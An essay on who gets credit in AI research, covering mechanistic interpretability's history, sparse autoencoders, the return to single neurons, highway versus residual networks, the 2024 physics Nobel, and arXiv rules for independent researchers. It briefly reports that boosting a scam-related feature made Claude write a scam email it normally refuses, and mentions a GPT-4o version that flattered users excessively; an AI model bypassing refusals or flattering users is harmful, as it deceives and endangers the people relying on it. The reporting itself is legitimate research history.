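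The newcomers repeated a whole debate about probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. Language-processing researchers were using probes by 2016. By 2018 they had noticed that some probes extracted more information from random numbers than from a trained model's activations, so a successful probe did not prove that the model had learned anything. They responded by using proper baselines and simpler probes, and by changing the activations to check whether the model used the property.

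Several years later the newer community began using its own probes. Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Researchers again objected that the probes did not show cause and effect, and by 2024 they were again proposing interventions to fix this.

Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence is examples like these and complaints on social media. They did not count how often newer papers overlook earlier ones. Both researchers come from the older community, but they discussed their paper with Nanda and Olah. They also found that popular tutorials often start the history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, which would explain how capable newcomers could miss five years of work without meaning to.

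### What the newer work added

The newcomers also asked questions that earlier researchers had not answered, for example about attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier words it draws on. In 2019 language-processing researchers found individual heads that behaved predictably, including some that followed grammatical relations. They had both correlational and causal evidence for this.

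The group at Anthropic went on to explain how heads work together in a mechanism it called an induction head. Given the sequence ABABA, one head finds an earlier A, another attends to what came after it, and the model predicts B. Knowing that a head tends to attend to a verb's object is useful, but it does not explain how a model continues a pattern it has never seen before. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier efforts, and that newer studies of attention have more often backed their claims with causal tests.

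Many of the older studies of neurons had also used causal tests, so the newer group did not invent them. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that in language, unlike in vision, the group's goals and methods directly continued an existing field. That seems right for probing, but for circuits it understates the step from describing single parts to explaining how they combine.

### Why the older community adopted the label

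The newcomers brought money and people. Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, granted millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS brought in researchers from outside machine learning. Student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that incoming doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

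Language-processing researchers who wanted a grant, good students or a larger audience had practical reasons to use the term "mechanistic interpretability", and they could do so without changing their work. After 2023, many did. Saphra and Wiegreffe also see a benefit in this, because they credit the newer community with making the whole field popular.

Companies now help bring the field together. In August 2025 Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability startup, organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers on the field's next five years. In a discussion paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) advised the field to "diversify away from AI safety", which had attracted much of its funding and many of its recruits.

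### Two papers on sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023, two teams published the same basic idea within weeks of each other. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept across several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It represents the activations x at one point in a model as a sum of fixed patterns d₁ to dₘ, called features:

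x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here b is a constant, and each f is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly a feature is present. There are usually more features than neurons. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The second term penalises the use of features, so a larger λ leaves more of them at zero. If the method works, each of the few active features stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or text in Arabic.

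Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Logan Riggs Smith, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* as a preprint in September 2023. ICLR accepted it for its 2024 conference. On 4 October, Anthropic (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Trenton Bricken and more than ten colleagues, in its own online series instead of in a journal or at a conference.

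Anthropic also wrote an announcement for general readers, which said that neurons nobody could interpret had until then been a "serious roadblock". Four days after the paper appeared, Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, linked to the announcement and wrote that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough". The blog Astral Codex Ten published a long explainer, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, which joked that the company claimed to have looked inside an AI "and seen its soul".

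Researchers in the field do credit Cunningham and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite both papers when they introduce the method, but they name only Anthropic's as having set off the wave of later research, for which they cite eleven studies from 2024. Some of those researchers may have been just as influenced by Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet, states that its team "pioneered the use of" dictionary learning, the broader family of methods to which sparse autoencoders belong. That is a fair description of the team's later work on large commercial models, but it is too strong as a claim about language models in general, since Cunningham and colleagues' preprint came out first and language-processing researchers had been studying sparse representations of words since at least 2018.

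The two papers are more alike than most matched pairs in citation studies, but they are a single pair. Anthropic's name is also only one possible reason it got more of the attention. It had a larger team, it wrote for the public as well as for specialists, and its earlier work on circuits had given it an audience that was waiting for more.

### The argument over Anthropic's 2024 paper

In May 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude, its commercial model. In one experiment the researchers strengthened a feature connected with scam emails, and Claude then wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Anthropic took this as evidence that features shape the model's behaviour rather than merely accompany certain topics.

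Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, had published ten predictions about the paper earlier that month. When it came out, he judged that it had achieved the first three, which included finding specific features relevant to safety, and none of the other seven. One of the seven was finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods could.

Casper gave each prediction a probability, p, and scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each prediction that came true and subtracting p for each that did not. The total was −0.74, and he concluded that the paper had underperformed. The score is weak evidence for that conclusion. It equals the number of achievements minus the sum of the probabilities, so with three achievements, the probabilities must have added up to 3.74, and the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one achievement. Everything he had given more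 than a 50% chance had happened, and everything below 50% had not.

His other criticisms do not depend on the score. He praised the experiments but argued that Anthropic kept showing selected examples instead of testing whether its methods beat simpler ones on practical tasks. The paper left out earlier research on "interpretability illusions", in which a neuron appears to have a clear meaning only because of the texts a researcher happened to use. He wrote that peer review might have caught such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in it. He also complained that the company and its staff promoted each new paper with a round of posts, and he wondered whether the research served safety or the company's image.

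Casper thought this publicity had done harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI being a black box. Commenters replied that the firm was responsible for its own false statement. Olah had told *The New York Times* that many challenges remained, but that the scariest one no longer looked like a roadblock.

Other commenters defended the paper's priorities. They argued that it had been unclear whether the method would work on a large model, and that outsiders could not test this themselves, though they could run many of the tests Casper wanted. Some thought eye-catching results were useful because they drew people into the field. When one asked why changing Claude's behaviour did not count as a practical task, Casper answered that the researchers should have chosen the changes in advance and compared their method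 with others. He acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult because training a sparse autoencoder takes so much computing power up front.

Casper's point about practical value held up for at least another year. In August 2025 Potts, who is enthusiastic about interpretability, wrote that he still could not point to a success story for it in AI safety. He gave the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree, where, as far as the public knew, people had noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without identifying any circuit.

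### Back to single neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked with Olah on the original circuits research and was now at Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay arguing that the field had abandoned neurons by mistake. The essay revisited the evidence that had persuaded him and many others. In 2020 he and Olah had presented a circuit in an image model where a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks they misread it, because nothing later in the network reads the car back out of those neurons. He had never seen a second example, and to his knowledge nobody has published one.

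Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons develop by branching from one pattern to related ones. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy" and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the end result might think the mixture was arbitrary. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used different tools and an older model. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function, and he calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

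The reaction was less cautious. Landymore (2026) covered the essay for the news site Futurism on 19 October in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another thought it the most important AI paper of the year. Potts considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said it gave the public an unrealistic picture, since researchers understood less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

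Most of the detailed evidence came afterwards. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, appeared on 10 November with Cammarata as a co-author. The team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random passages with 95% accuracy. Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic.

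The figure of 92.2% came from one model. Writing under a pseudonym, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In all four families of ordinary models, larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many for each word or part of a word it processed. A person trying to follow its reasoning would have more to read, even if each neuron were clear. This weakens the case for Cammarata's optimism, but it does not contradict his main claim, because the study did not test whether each neuron had only one job.

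Support for that claim came from Anthropic, which had argued the opposite in 2023, writing that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of a gospel. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

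A second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons against other methods on practical tasks, as Casper had asked of the 2024 work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

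### Which earlier studies the new papers cite

Saphra and Wiegreffe list six studies from 2017 to 2020 that linked individual neurons in language models to things such as sentiment, syntax or particular words. Most were by language-processing researchers, some of whom have continued this work. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, for example, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues proposed a way to compare the many existing methods for interpreting neurons.

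Cammarata opens his essay with a summary that names four earlier works, three of which he helped write. The fourth is Anthropic's 2023 paper. This selection is natural for an essay correcting his own conclusions, and it presents the history as one community changing its mind. He traces the idea of branching neurons to what he calls a forgotten subsection of a 2021 paper he co-wrote, so researchers can overlook their own work too.

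Tigges and colleagues give a much fuller history. Their introduction starts with image research from 2012 and names eight studies, from 2021 to 2026, by people who kept studying neurons after the field had largely moved to sparse autoencoders. It includes one of the six studies on Saphra and Wiegreffe's list, OpenAI's 2017 discovery of a neuron that tracks sentiment.

Shone and Dunlap begin with the case against neurons and cite twelve works for it, all from 2020 or later and none from that list. One of the twelve is the research on interpretability illusions that Casper criticised Anthropic for omitting in 2024. Introductions name only a selection of earlier work, so a missing study is weak evidence of neglect. But newcomers read introductions first, and someone who started with these three would learn a good deal about Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire but very little about the researchers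 who were studying neurons in language models in 2019.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from its long-term plan of breaking models down into understandable components. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting a model's unstated bad intentions. Saphra and Wiegreffe had predicted in 2024 that alignment researchers might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability and take some of the money with them. They expected others to continue the work, as language-processing researchers had been doing before the label existed.

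## Who is credited when several people find the same thing

Researchers often make the same discovery independently, as the two teams that published sparse autoencoders within weeks of each other did. Merton, who named the Matthew effect, called these discoveries "multiples". Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz's development of calculus is another example. The discoveries may also be years apart, with one person repeating something that a stranger has already published.

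When several people make the same discovery, usually only one of them gets their name on it. The statistician Stephen Stigler proposed in 1980 that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. Georges Lemaître, for example, derived Hubble's law two years before Edwin Hubble. Stigler's law is an exaggeration, and its name is partly a joke, since Stigler credited the idea to Merton. But people tend to name a discovery once it has become important, and by then they mostly know the person who made it important.

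Whether credit is fair depends on what it is for. People can be credited for finding an idea first, developing it into something others can use, showing that it works at scale, or making it known. In AI, different people have often done these things.

### Highway networks and residual networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. More layers should let it compute more complicated things, but until 2015 very deep networks often did worse than shallower ones, even on the data used to train them. Two groups solved this the same way, by letting a layer's input also skip past the layer unchanged.

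The first group worked at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. An ordinary layer turns its input x into H(x). In May 2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed a layer that mixes H(x) with a copy of the input:

y = T·H(x) + (1 − T)·x

T is a "gate", a value between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set for each input. When T is 0 the layer copies x, and when T is 1 it behaves like an ordinary layer. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks with up to 100 layers this way and had started training one with 900. They published a longer paper, *Training Very Deep Networks*, in July 2015.

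In December a team at Microsoft, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced the residual network, or ResNet, which has no gates:

y = F(x) + x

A residual layer learns only a correction, F, to its input. It is closely related to a highway layer, whose formula can be rewritten as y = x + T·(H(x) − x), which is a residual layer with F = T·(H(x) − x). Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, describe a ResNet as a highway network with its gates fixed open. This is true of the general version in the May paper, which has separate gates for H(x) and x, but not of the version in that paper's experiments, whose gates, T and 1 − T, cannot both be 1.

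Kaiming He and colleagues cited both highway papers but called them "concurrent", although the first had come out seven months earlier. They pointed out that their own shortcuts had no extra parameters and never closed, and noted, fairly, that highway networks had not become more accurate at extreme depths. Srivastava and colleagues had trained very deep networks, but their most accurate one on a standard set of small images had only 19 layers. On the same images, the ResNet error rate fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110. A combination of ResNets with up to 152 layers then won the 2015 ImageNet contest, the best-known competition in image recognition.

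Highway networks might have done nearly as well with the same effort. Greff and colleagues later trained a 50-layer ResNet and a 50-layer highway network with about the same number of parameters. The ResNet's top five guesses missed the correct label for 7.17% of ImageNet images, compared with 7.53% for the highway network. In a language model, gated layers did clearly better than residual ones. The researchers were defending their own invention and called the experiments preliminary, but the results suggest that gates were not a serious handicap.

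Schmidhuber (2025), in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, notes that the ResNet paper is the most cited scientific article of the century. An analysis in *Nature* that year put its citations at roughly 100,000 to 250,000, depending on the database, while the highway papers have a few thousand each. IDSIA was first, and had adapted the idea from the LSTM, an earlier network that Schmidhuber had co-invented. Microsoft simplified the design, showed that it worked at scale and made it known by winning the contest. Many of the citations come from people who used a ResNet and reasonably cite the paper that introduced it, but the gap is far too large as a division of credit for the underlying idea. Microsoft's name may have helped, but Schmidhuber was already well known, so this was not a famous group overshadowing an unknown one.

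### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for work on neural networks. Hopfield's best-known contribution, from 1982, is a network that stores memories. Each unit i has a state s, which is 1 (on) or 0 (off). It adds up the signals from the other units, each multiplied by the strength w of the connection between them:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

The unit switches on if hᵢ is above zero and off otherwise. The connection strengths reflect patterns the network should remember, so if it starts from a damaged pattern, such as a misspelled word, it tends to settle into the nearest stored one. To explain why it settles, Hopfield gave the network an energy:

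E = −(the sum of wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs of units)

Switching unit i on changes the energy E by −hᵢ. The unit switches on only when hᵢ is positive, so the energy falls. Switching it off changes E by +hᵢ, and this happens only when hᵢ is zero or negative. The energy therefore never rises, and the network eventually stops changing.

Schmidhuber has been the most persistent critic of Hopfield and Hinton's Nobel Prize. He set out his case in March 2025 in a mailing-list reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), which announced a discussion of the prize. He argued that Shun-ichi Amari had published essentially the same network in Japan in 1972, ten years before Hopfield. Hopfield's 1982 paper cited later work by Amari on another subject, but not the 1972 paper. Schmidhuber also objected that Hinton had not cited Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, who trained deep networks in Ukraine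 in 1965. He called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism", a term he also applies to unintentional failures to give credit. His post documents missing citations but does not show that anyone copied. In *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI, yet they’re being written out*, the historian Hansun Hsiung calls Amari's algorithm mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's but describes the North American researchers as working separately.

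Schmidhuber accepts that Hopfield added an analysis of how much the network can store, and a proof that it settles when units update one at a time. Amari's units all updated at once, which can stop a network from settling. Suppose two units each copy the other's state, and one starts on and the other off. If both update at once, they keep swapping states forever. If they take turns, they end up both on or both off. Schmidhuber says this hardly matters in practice, and he is right that modern AI systems don't rely on such networks, but it matters to the theory, which is what attracted physicists.

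*Physics Today*, the American Institute of Physics' magazine, describes a "flurry" of physicists entering the field in the 1980s because of Hopfield's work. Amari's earlier paper had not had that effect, perhaps partly because it came out when computing was, by Schmidhuber's estimate, about 100 times more expensive. *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*, a profile of Amari from Japan's science and technology agency (JST), describes the Japanese research as rather ahead of its time.

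Stephen Grossberg, another early neural network researcher, also claimed priority. In *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, he wrote that he had been too busy building the field, including a society and a journal, to fight for credit. In an email that Grossberg reposted with his answers, the physicist Sara Solla replied that he was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper and its 27,946 citations. Citations measure the paper's influence, not whether its ideas were new. A passage in Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* makes this point about Paul Werbos, an early user of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks: "good marketing does not imply priority".

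The prize committee seems to have valued showing what a method could do more than inventing it first. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) states that Hinton and two colleagues "reinvented" backpropagation in 1986. The committee gave more weight to their demonstration that networks could use it to learn tasks that had been impossible for simpler networks. Amari's 1972 paper appears only in a group of six references, without his name in the text. Even Steve Hanson, whom Marcus describes as a long-time defender of Hinton, agreed that the committee did not know the field's history very well.

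Amari (2024), in *Comment from Dr. Shun-ichi Amari*, wrote that he was "very pleased" with the Nobel Prize, which went to two people although three can share it. His generosity doesn't settle whether he should have been the third. Hopfield has a strong claim for the theory and for making the subject known, but the prize was for "foundational discoveries", and Amari published the central one first.

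### A hobbyist and a Meta team

Schmidhuber's complaint is mostly about missing citations. In a case from June 2023, a company did credit an outsider. Meta's LLaMA language models could process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. They track each token's position by rotating some of the numbers that represent it, using larger angles for later positions. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the angles are outside the range used in training, and the output quickly turns to nonsense.

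A hobbyist using the name kaiokendev was training a fiction-writing model called SuperHOT and found a remarkably simple solution, which is to squeeze the positions into the familiar range. If L is the old limit and L′ the new one, the model treats position m as

m × L / L′

With a new limit of 8,192, position 6,000 becomes 1,500. The model needs only a little extra training to handle fractional positions. kaiokendev published the method in a blog post, and other hobbyists on Reddit and GitHub soon adopted it.

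Within days, Shouyuan Chen and three colleagues at Meta published *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, which proposed the same formula. In the introduction, they credit kaiokendev's post as concurrent work they had heard of just before release. They also mention the discussions on Reddit and GitHub, then explain that they had extended models with up to 65 billion parameters to as many as 32,768 tokens and had a mathematical argument for why squeezing positions is more stable than going past the old limit. Experiments on that scale very likely began before the blog post appeared, so there is little reason to doubt that the team found the method independently.

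kaiokendev was first in public, and Meta did more to develop the idea and test it at scale. Both made it known, though to different audiences. The acknowledgement let later researchers credit both, as *YaRN*, a well-known follow-up paper, did. It could not make the rewards equal. Citations to the paper count toward its authors' h-indices, while a blog post under a pseudonym usually counts toward nobody's.

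### Two reasoning models on the same day

On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies released models that work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5. OpenAI had announced o1, which used the same general idea, four months earlier, but had not explained how it trained the model. Both Chinese companies published detailed reports.

Their methods were similar. Each model made several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training compared each attempt's score with the average score. If one of four attempts is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is ¼. The right attempt is ¾ above average and the wrong ones are ¼ below, so training makes the right one more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek also divided these differences by the spread of the scores. Both teams found that they did not need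 more complicated techniques, such as having a second model grade every step.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Could interpret images | No | Yes |
| Weights at release | Free to download | Not released |

A week later, few people outside China had heard of Kimi k1.5, but DeepSeek's free app was at the top of Apple's US download chart and the chipmaker Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day.

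Public fame does not explain the difference. Moonshot had Alibaba's backing and one of the most popular chatbots in China, while DeepSeek belonged to a hedge fund and did little marketing. AI researchers abroad knew DeepSeek better, but largely because it had been giving its models away. Its V3 model, released a few weeks earlier, had impressed them because the final training run reportedly cost only $5.6 million. Many news stories then gave that figure as the whole cost of R1, although it left out earlier research and experiments.

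Open weights are a better explanation. Anyone could test R1, run it on their own computers or build on it, and researchers who did so had a reason to cite DeepSeek. The price also mattered. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, which made R1 a business story as well as a technical one. The free app helped ordinary users try the model, but a free app was not enough by itself, since Kimi was also free to use within days.

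Moonshot's next big release fits this explanation. In July 2025 it made the weights of Kimi K2 free to download, and K2 got far more attention abroad than k1.5 had. But K2 was also a much larger model, and by then people were watching Chinese laboratories because of DeepSeek. Some of the extra credit R1 received was also for a distinct scientific result, since DeepSeek showed with a version called R1-Zero that a model could learn to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples.

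### Planting a flag

Researchers who fear that someone else will publish first can post a preprint early, sometimes before the work is finished. Feldman and colleagues call this "flag-planting" when the aim is to claim an idea. They quote the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, who complained that well-known groups in particular posted preliminary work because doing so had almost no downside for them.

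Feldman and colleagues worried about cases where two researchers develop the same method at the same time, but one posts it immediately and the other waits for a conference to accept it. Readers may then credit the first with the whole idea, even if both papers later appear at the same conference. Feldman and colleagues found that papers posted early received 65% more citations, which is consistent with this concern. The advantage was 75% when they counted only citations from papers that made substantial use of the cited work and shared no authors with it. They adjusted for how long each paper had been on arXiv, so extra time online does not explain the difference.

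But they did not compare rivals with the same idea. They also included only papers that a leading conference eventually accepted, which leaves out early claims to ideas that failed. A more direct test would be to find pairs of papers that report the same result and check whether the earlier one gets more citations and, if so, how much earlier it has to appear.

The highway networks paper appeared in May 2015, before the residual networks paper in December, but being early was clearly not enough to secure credit. A dated preprint does at least provide evidence in a later dispute, since the order of the dates is hard to dispute. Researchers have the strongest incentive to rush when a rival is close behind, which is also when the field would lose least by waiting.

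### What would have been lost

Cases where several people independently find the same thing suggest that credit for famous discoveries is often exaggerated. If two people make a discovery within days of each other, it would have been delayed by only days if one of them had not made it.

How often this happens is hard to measure, but Price tried in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. The expected number of apples that exactly k people reach for is close to

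1,000 / (e × k!)

where e is about 2.718 and k! is 1 × 2 × … × k (and 1 when k is zero). He compared this with a list of 264 multiples that Merton had compiled with Elinor Barber.

| People who find the same thing | Price's apples | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Unknown |
| One | 368 | Not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

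The fit is good except at the bottom, where some discoveries seem to have been especially easy to reach. In this model, 632 apples have at least one picker, and 368 of those (58%) have only one and would have stayed on the tree without that person. So multiples can be common even if most discoveries depend on a single person. However, Price chose the number of apples himself. The real number of multiples is also surely higher than the list suggests, because people often abandon their own version when someone else publishes the same result first. And an apple left on the tree may be picked the following year.

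Crediting people by what would have been lost without them can give odd results. Suppose Ana and Ben each find the same idea, worth 100 points. Either one would have found it without the other, so by this measure neither deserves credit. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each person adds across every possible order of arrival. Whoever comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so they get 50 each.

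The method can also credit people for later work. Suppose Carla can make the idea work at scale, which adds 60 points, but only once somebody has found it. She adds nothing if she arrives first, which happens a third of the time, and 60 otherwise, so she gets 40. Ana and Ben get 60 each. But the shares depend on whether people are counted separately or as a team. If Ana and Ben were a single team, they would get 130 together instead of 120, and Carla would get 30. The method also requires knowing what each person would have achieved without the others, which is what people disagree about in most priority disputes.

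Others reply that people deserve recognition for work they did, even if somebody else would have done it without them. People judge harm the same way, and still blame someone who does something reckless when a rival was about to do the same. It is also easy to say afterwards that somebody else would have made a discovery. Only two people are known for inventing calculus, which suggests that few could have.

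This reply justifies crediting everyone who did the work, including those who came second without knowing it, but it doesn't justify giving nearly all the credit to one of them. The argument about what would have been lost is more useful for deciding how large a prize or reputation should be, and it does not always support giving the most to whoever was first. Without Amari's 1972 paper, physicists would probably still have taken up neural networks in the 1980s, because Hopfield's paper drew them in.

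## What this means for independent researchers

Some independent researchers are retired or between degrees, and others write papers in the evenings after unrelated jobs. They are hard to count because databases infer an author's employer from the affiliation on the paper, and a blank entry can mean that the author has no employer or that the database missed the affiliation. Funding is no better a guide, since many authors whose papers name no funder receive a university salary.

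A university gives its researchers a recognisable affiliation, pays many of their expenses, and provides colleagues who will read their drafts and vouch for them. Independent researchers have to find substitutes for all of this, starting with permission to post a paper.

### Permission to post

For years, an email address at a recognised university or research institute was usually enough to let a newcomer post on arXiv. Since 21 January 2026, the address alone has not been enough, and people posting in a field for the first time generally need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in that field. arXiv's guide for mathematicians, *Math Endorsement*, allows automatic endorsement only for people who have both an institutional address and a registered claim to a paper that a co-author submitted. A mathematician who has papers on arXiv but has lost a university address does not qualify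 for automatic endorsement.

Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in the field within the past five years. arXiv asks them to know the person or see the paper, and to check that the paper suits the field and the author knows the basics, but not to review it. One endorsement is enough. arXiv suggests that students ask their thesis adviser or another professor in their department, which doesn't help people who have no department. They can look up which authors of related papers are able to endorse, then write to one, but some refuse on principle. One astronomer who receives many requests has announced a policy of refusing them all, for lack of time to sort through them.

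The January change also removed an advantage for newcomers at universities, which made the rules formally more equal. In practice, students can still easily find an endorser at their university. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher argued that the system puts people like them at a structural disadvantage, and proposed a provisional route in which arXiv would assess such submissions itself. The researcher had also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. By the researcher's account, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions".

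arXiv introduced or tightened four rules within a year.

| Date | Rule | Likely effect on independent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers must pass peer review elsewhere first | Delays papers that need no expensive computing |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer secures endorsement by itself | They must find an endorser, often a stranger |
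| May 2026 | Unchecked AI output can bring a one-year suspension | They may have no colleague to catch a mistake first |
| 1 October 2026 | Two new submissions a month, and three active at once | Small for anyone who writes fewer than 24 papers a year |

The reason for all four is the volume of submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Boboris (2026) reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators.

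*Attention Authors* (2025) announced the first of the changes, which covers articles that review existing research and papers that argue for a position. arXiv explained, in remarks quoted by 404 Media, that it received hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to produce. Many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv had never officially accepted these kinds of papers, but its moderators used to let some through if they were interesting and came from a known researcher. The new rule removes that advantage, but it also makes an unknown author with a good review article wait months for a journal or conference to accept it before posting it on arXiv.

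Stanford responded by pointing its authors to the Stanford Digital Repository, where they can post such papers immediately. Independent researchers can use Zenodo, an open repository that hosts the open letter, but papers posted there do not appear in arXiv's daily list.

arXiv allows authors to use AI tools if they disclose significant use and take responsibility for the result. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv suspends authors only when there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or an instruction from the model that the author forgot to delete.

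### Who is flooding arXiv?

How likely each rule is to work depends on who is sending the weak papers. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told the ethnographer Ranjit Singh (2025) that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from established authors lowering their standards. A year later Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors who each send many low-quality papers, and said good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault, 2026).

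Both accounts may be right, because arXiv changed its endorsement rule in the time between them, and the change may have kept out many newcomers. A monthly cap would limit Dietterich's prolific authors but not thousands of people who submit one paper each. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month, about 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, which arXiv calls a stopgap.

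Avasthi (2026) objected that the cap makes the pace of science depend on volunteers' spare time, when AI tools can take a researcher from a question to a result in days. Rejected papers also count towards the cap. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting, which someone who works alone cannot do. But few people can produce more than two careful papers a month, even with AI tools, and most independent researchers would probably gain more from a shorter queue than they would lose from the cap.

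### Paying for research and getting it reviewed

Independent researchers usually pay for their own computing, which limits what they can study. Nobody can train a leading model on a personal budget, but plenty of useful research costs little, including theory, reanalysis of public data, and experiments on small models or models anyone can download, such as inneratom-ai's study of neurons.

Conferences generally require at least one author per accepted paper to register, and an author without an employer may have to pay for the registration, flight and hotel personally. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is a cheaper way to get a paper reviewed, because it charges authors nothing and requires no travel.

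Reviewing also takes time. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) requires nearly all authors to register as reviewers or area chairs, and papers whose authors miss the deadline are rejected unread. Reviewing is part of a professor's job, but independent researchers do it unpaid. Their own papers may also get lower scores if reviewers learn from a preprint that the author is little known.

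### Forums, fellowships and grants in AI safety

Researchers without an institution have unusually many alternatives in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes these alternatives as a parallel world in which young researchers can train, find money and publish without going through a university. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the AI safety field.

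Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a public forum. Readers often reply quickly and in detail, which gives an isolated author feedback similar to a colleague's. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective. It admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. Unaffiliated people can therefore join on the strength of their work, which is almost the opposite of arXiv's old rule about email addresses.

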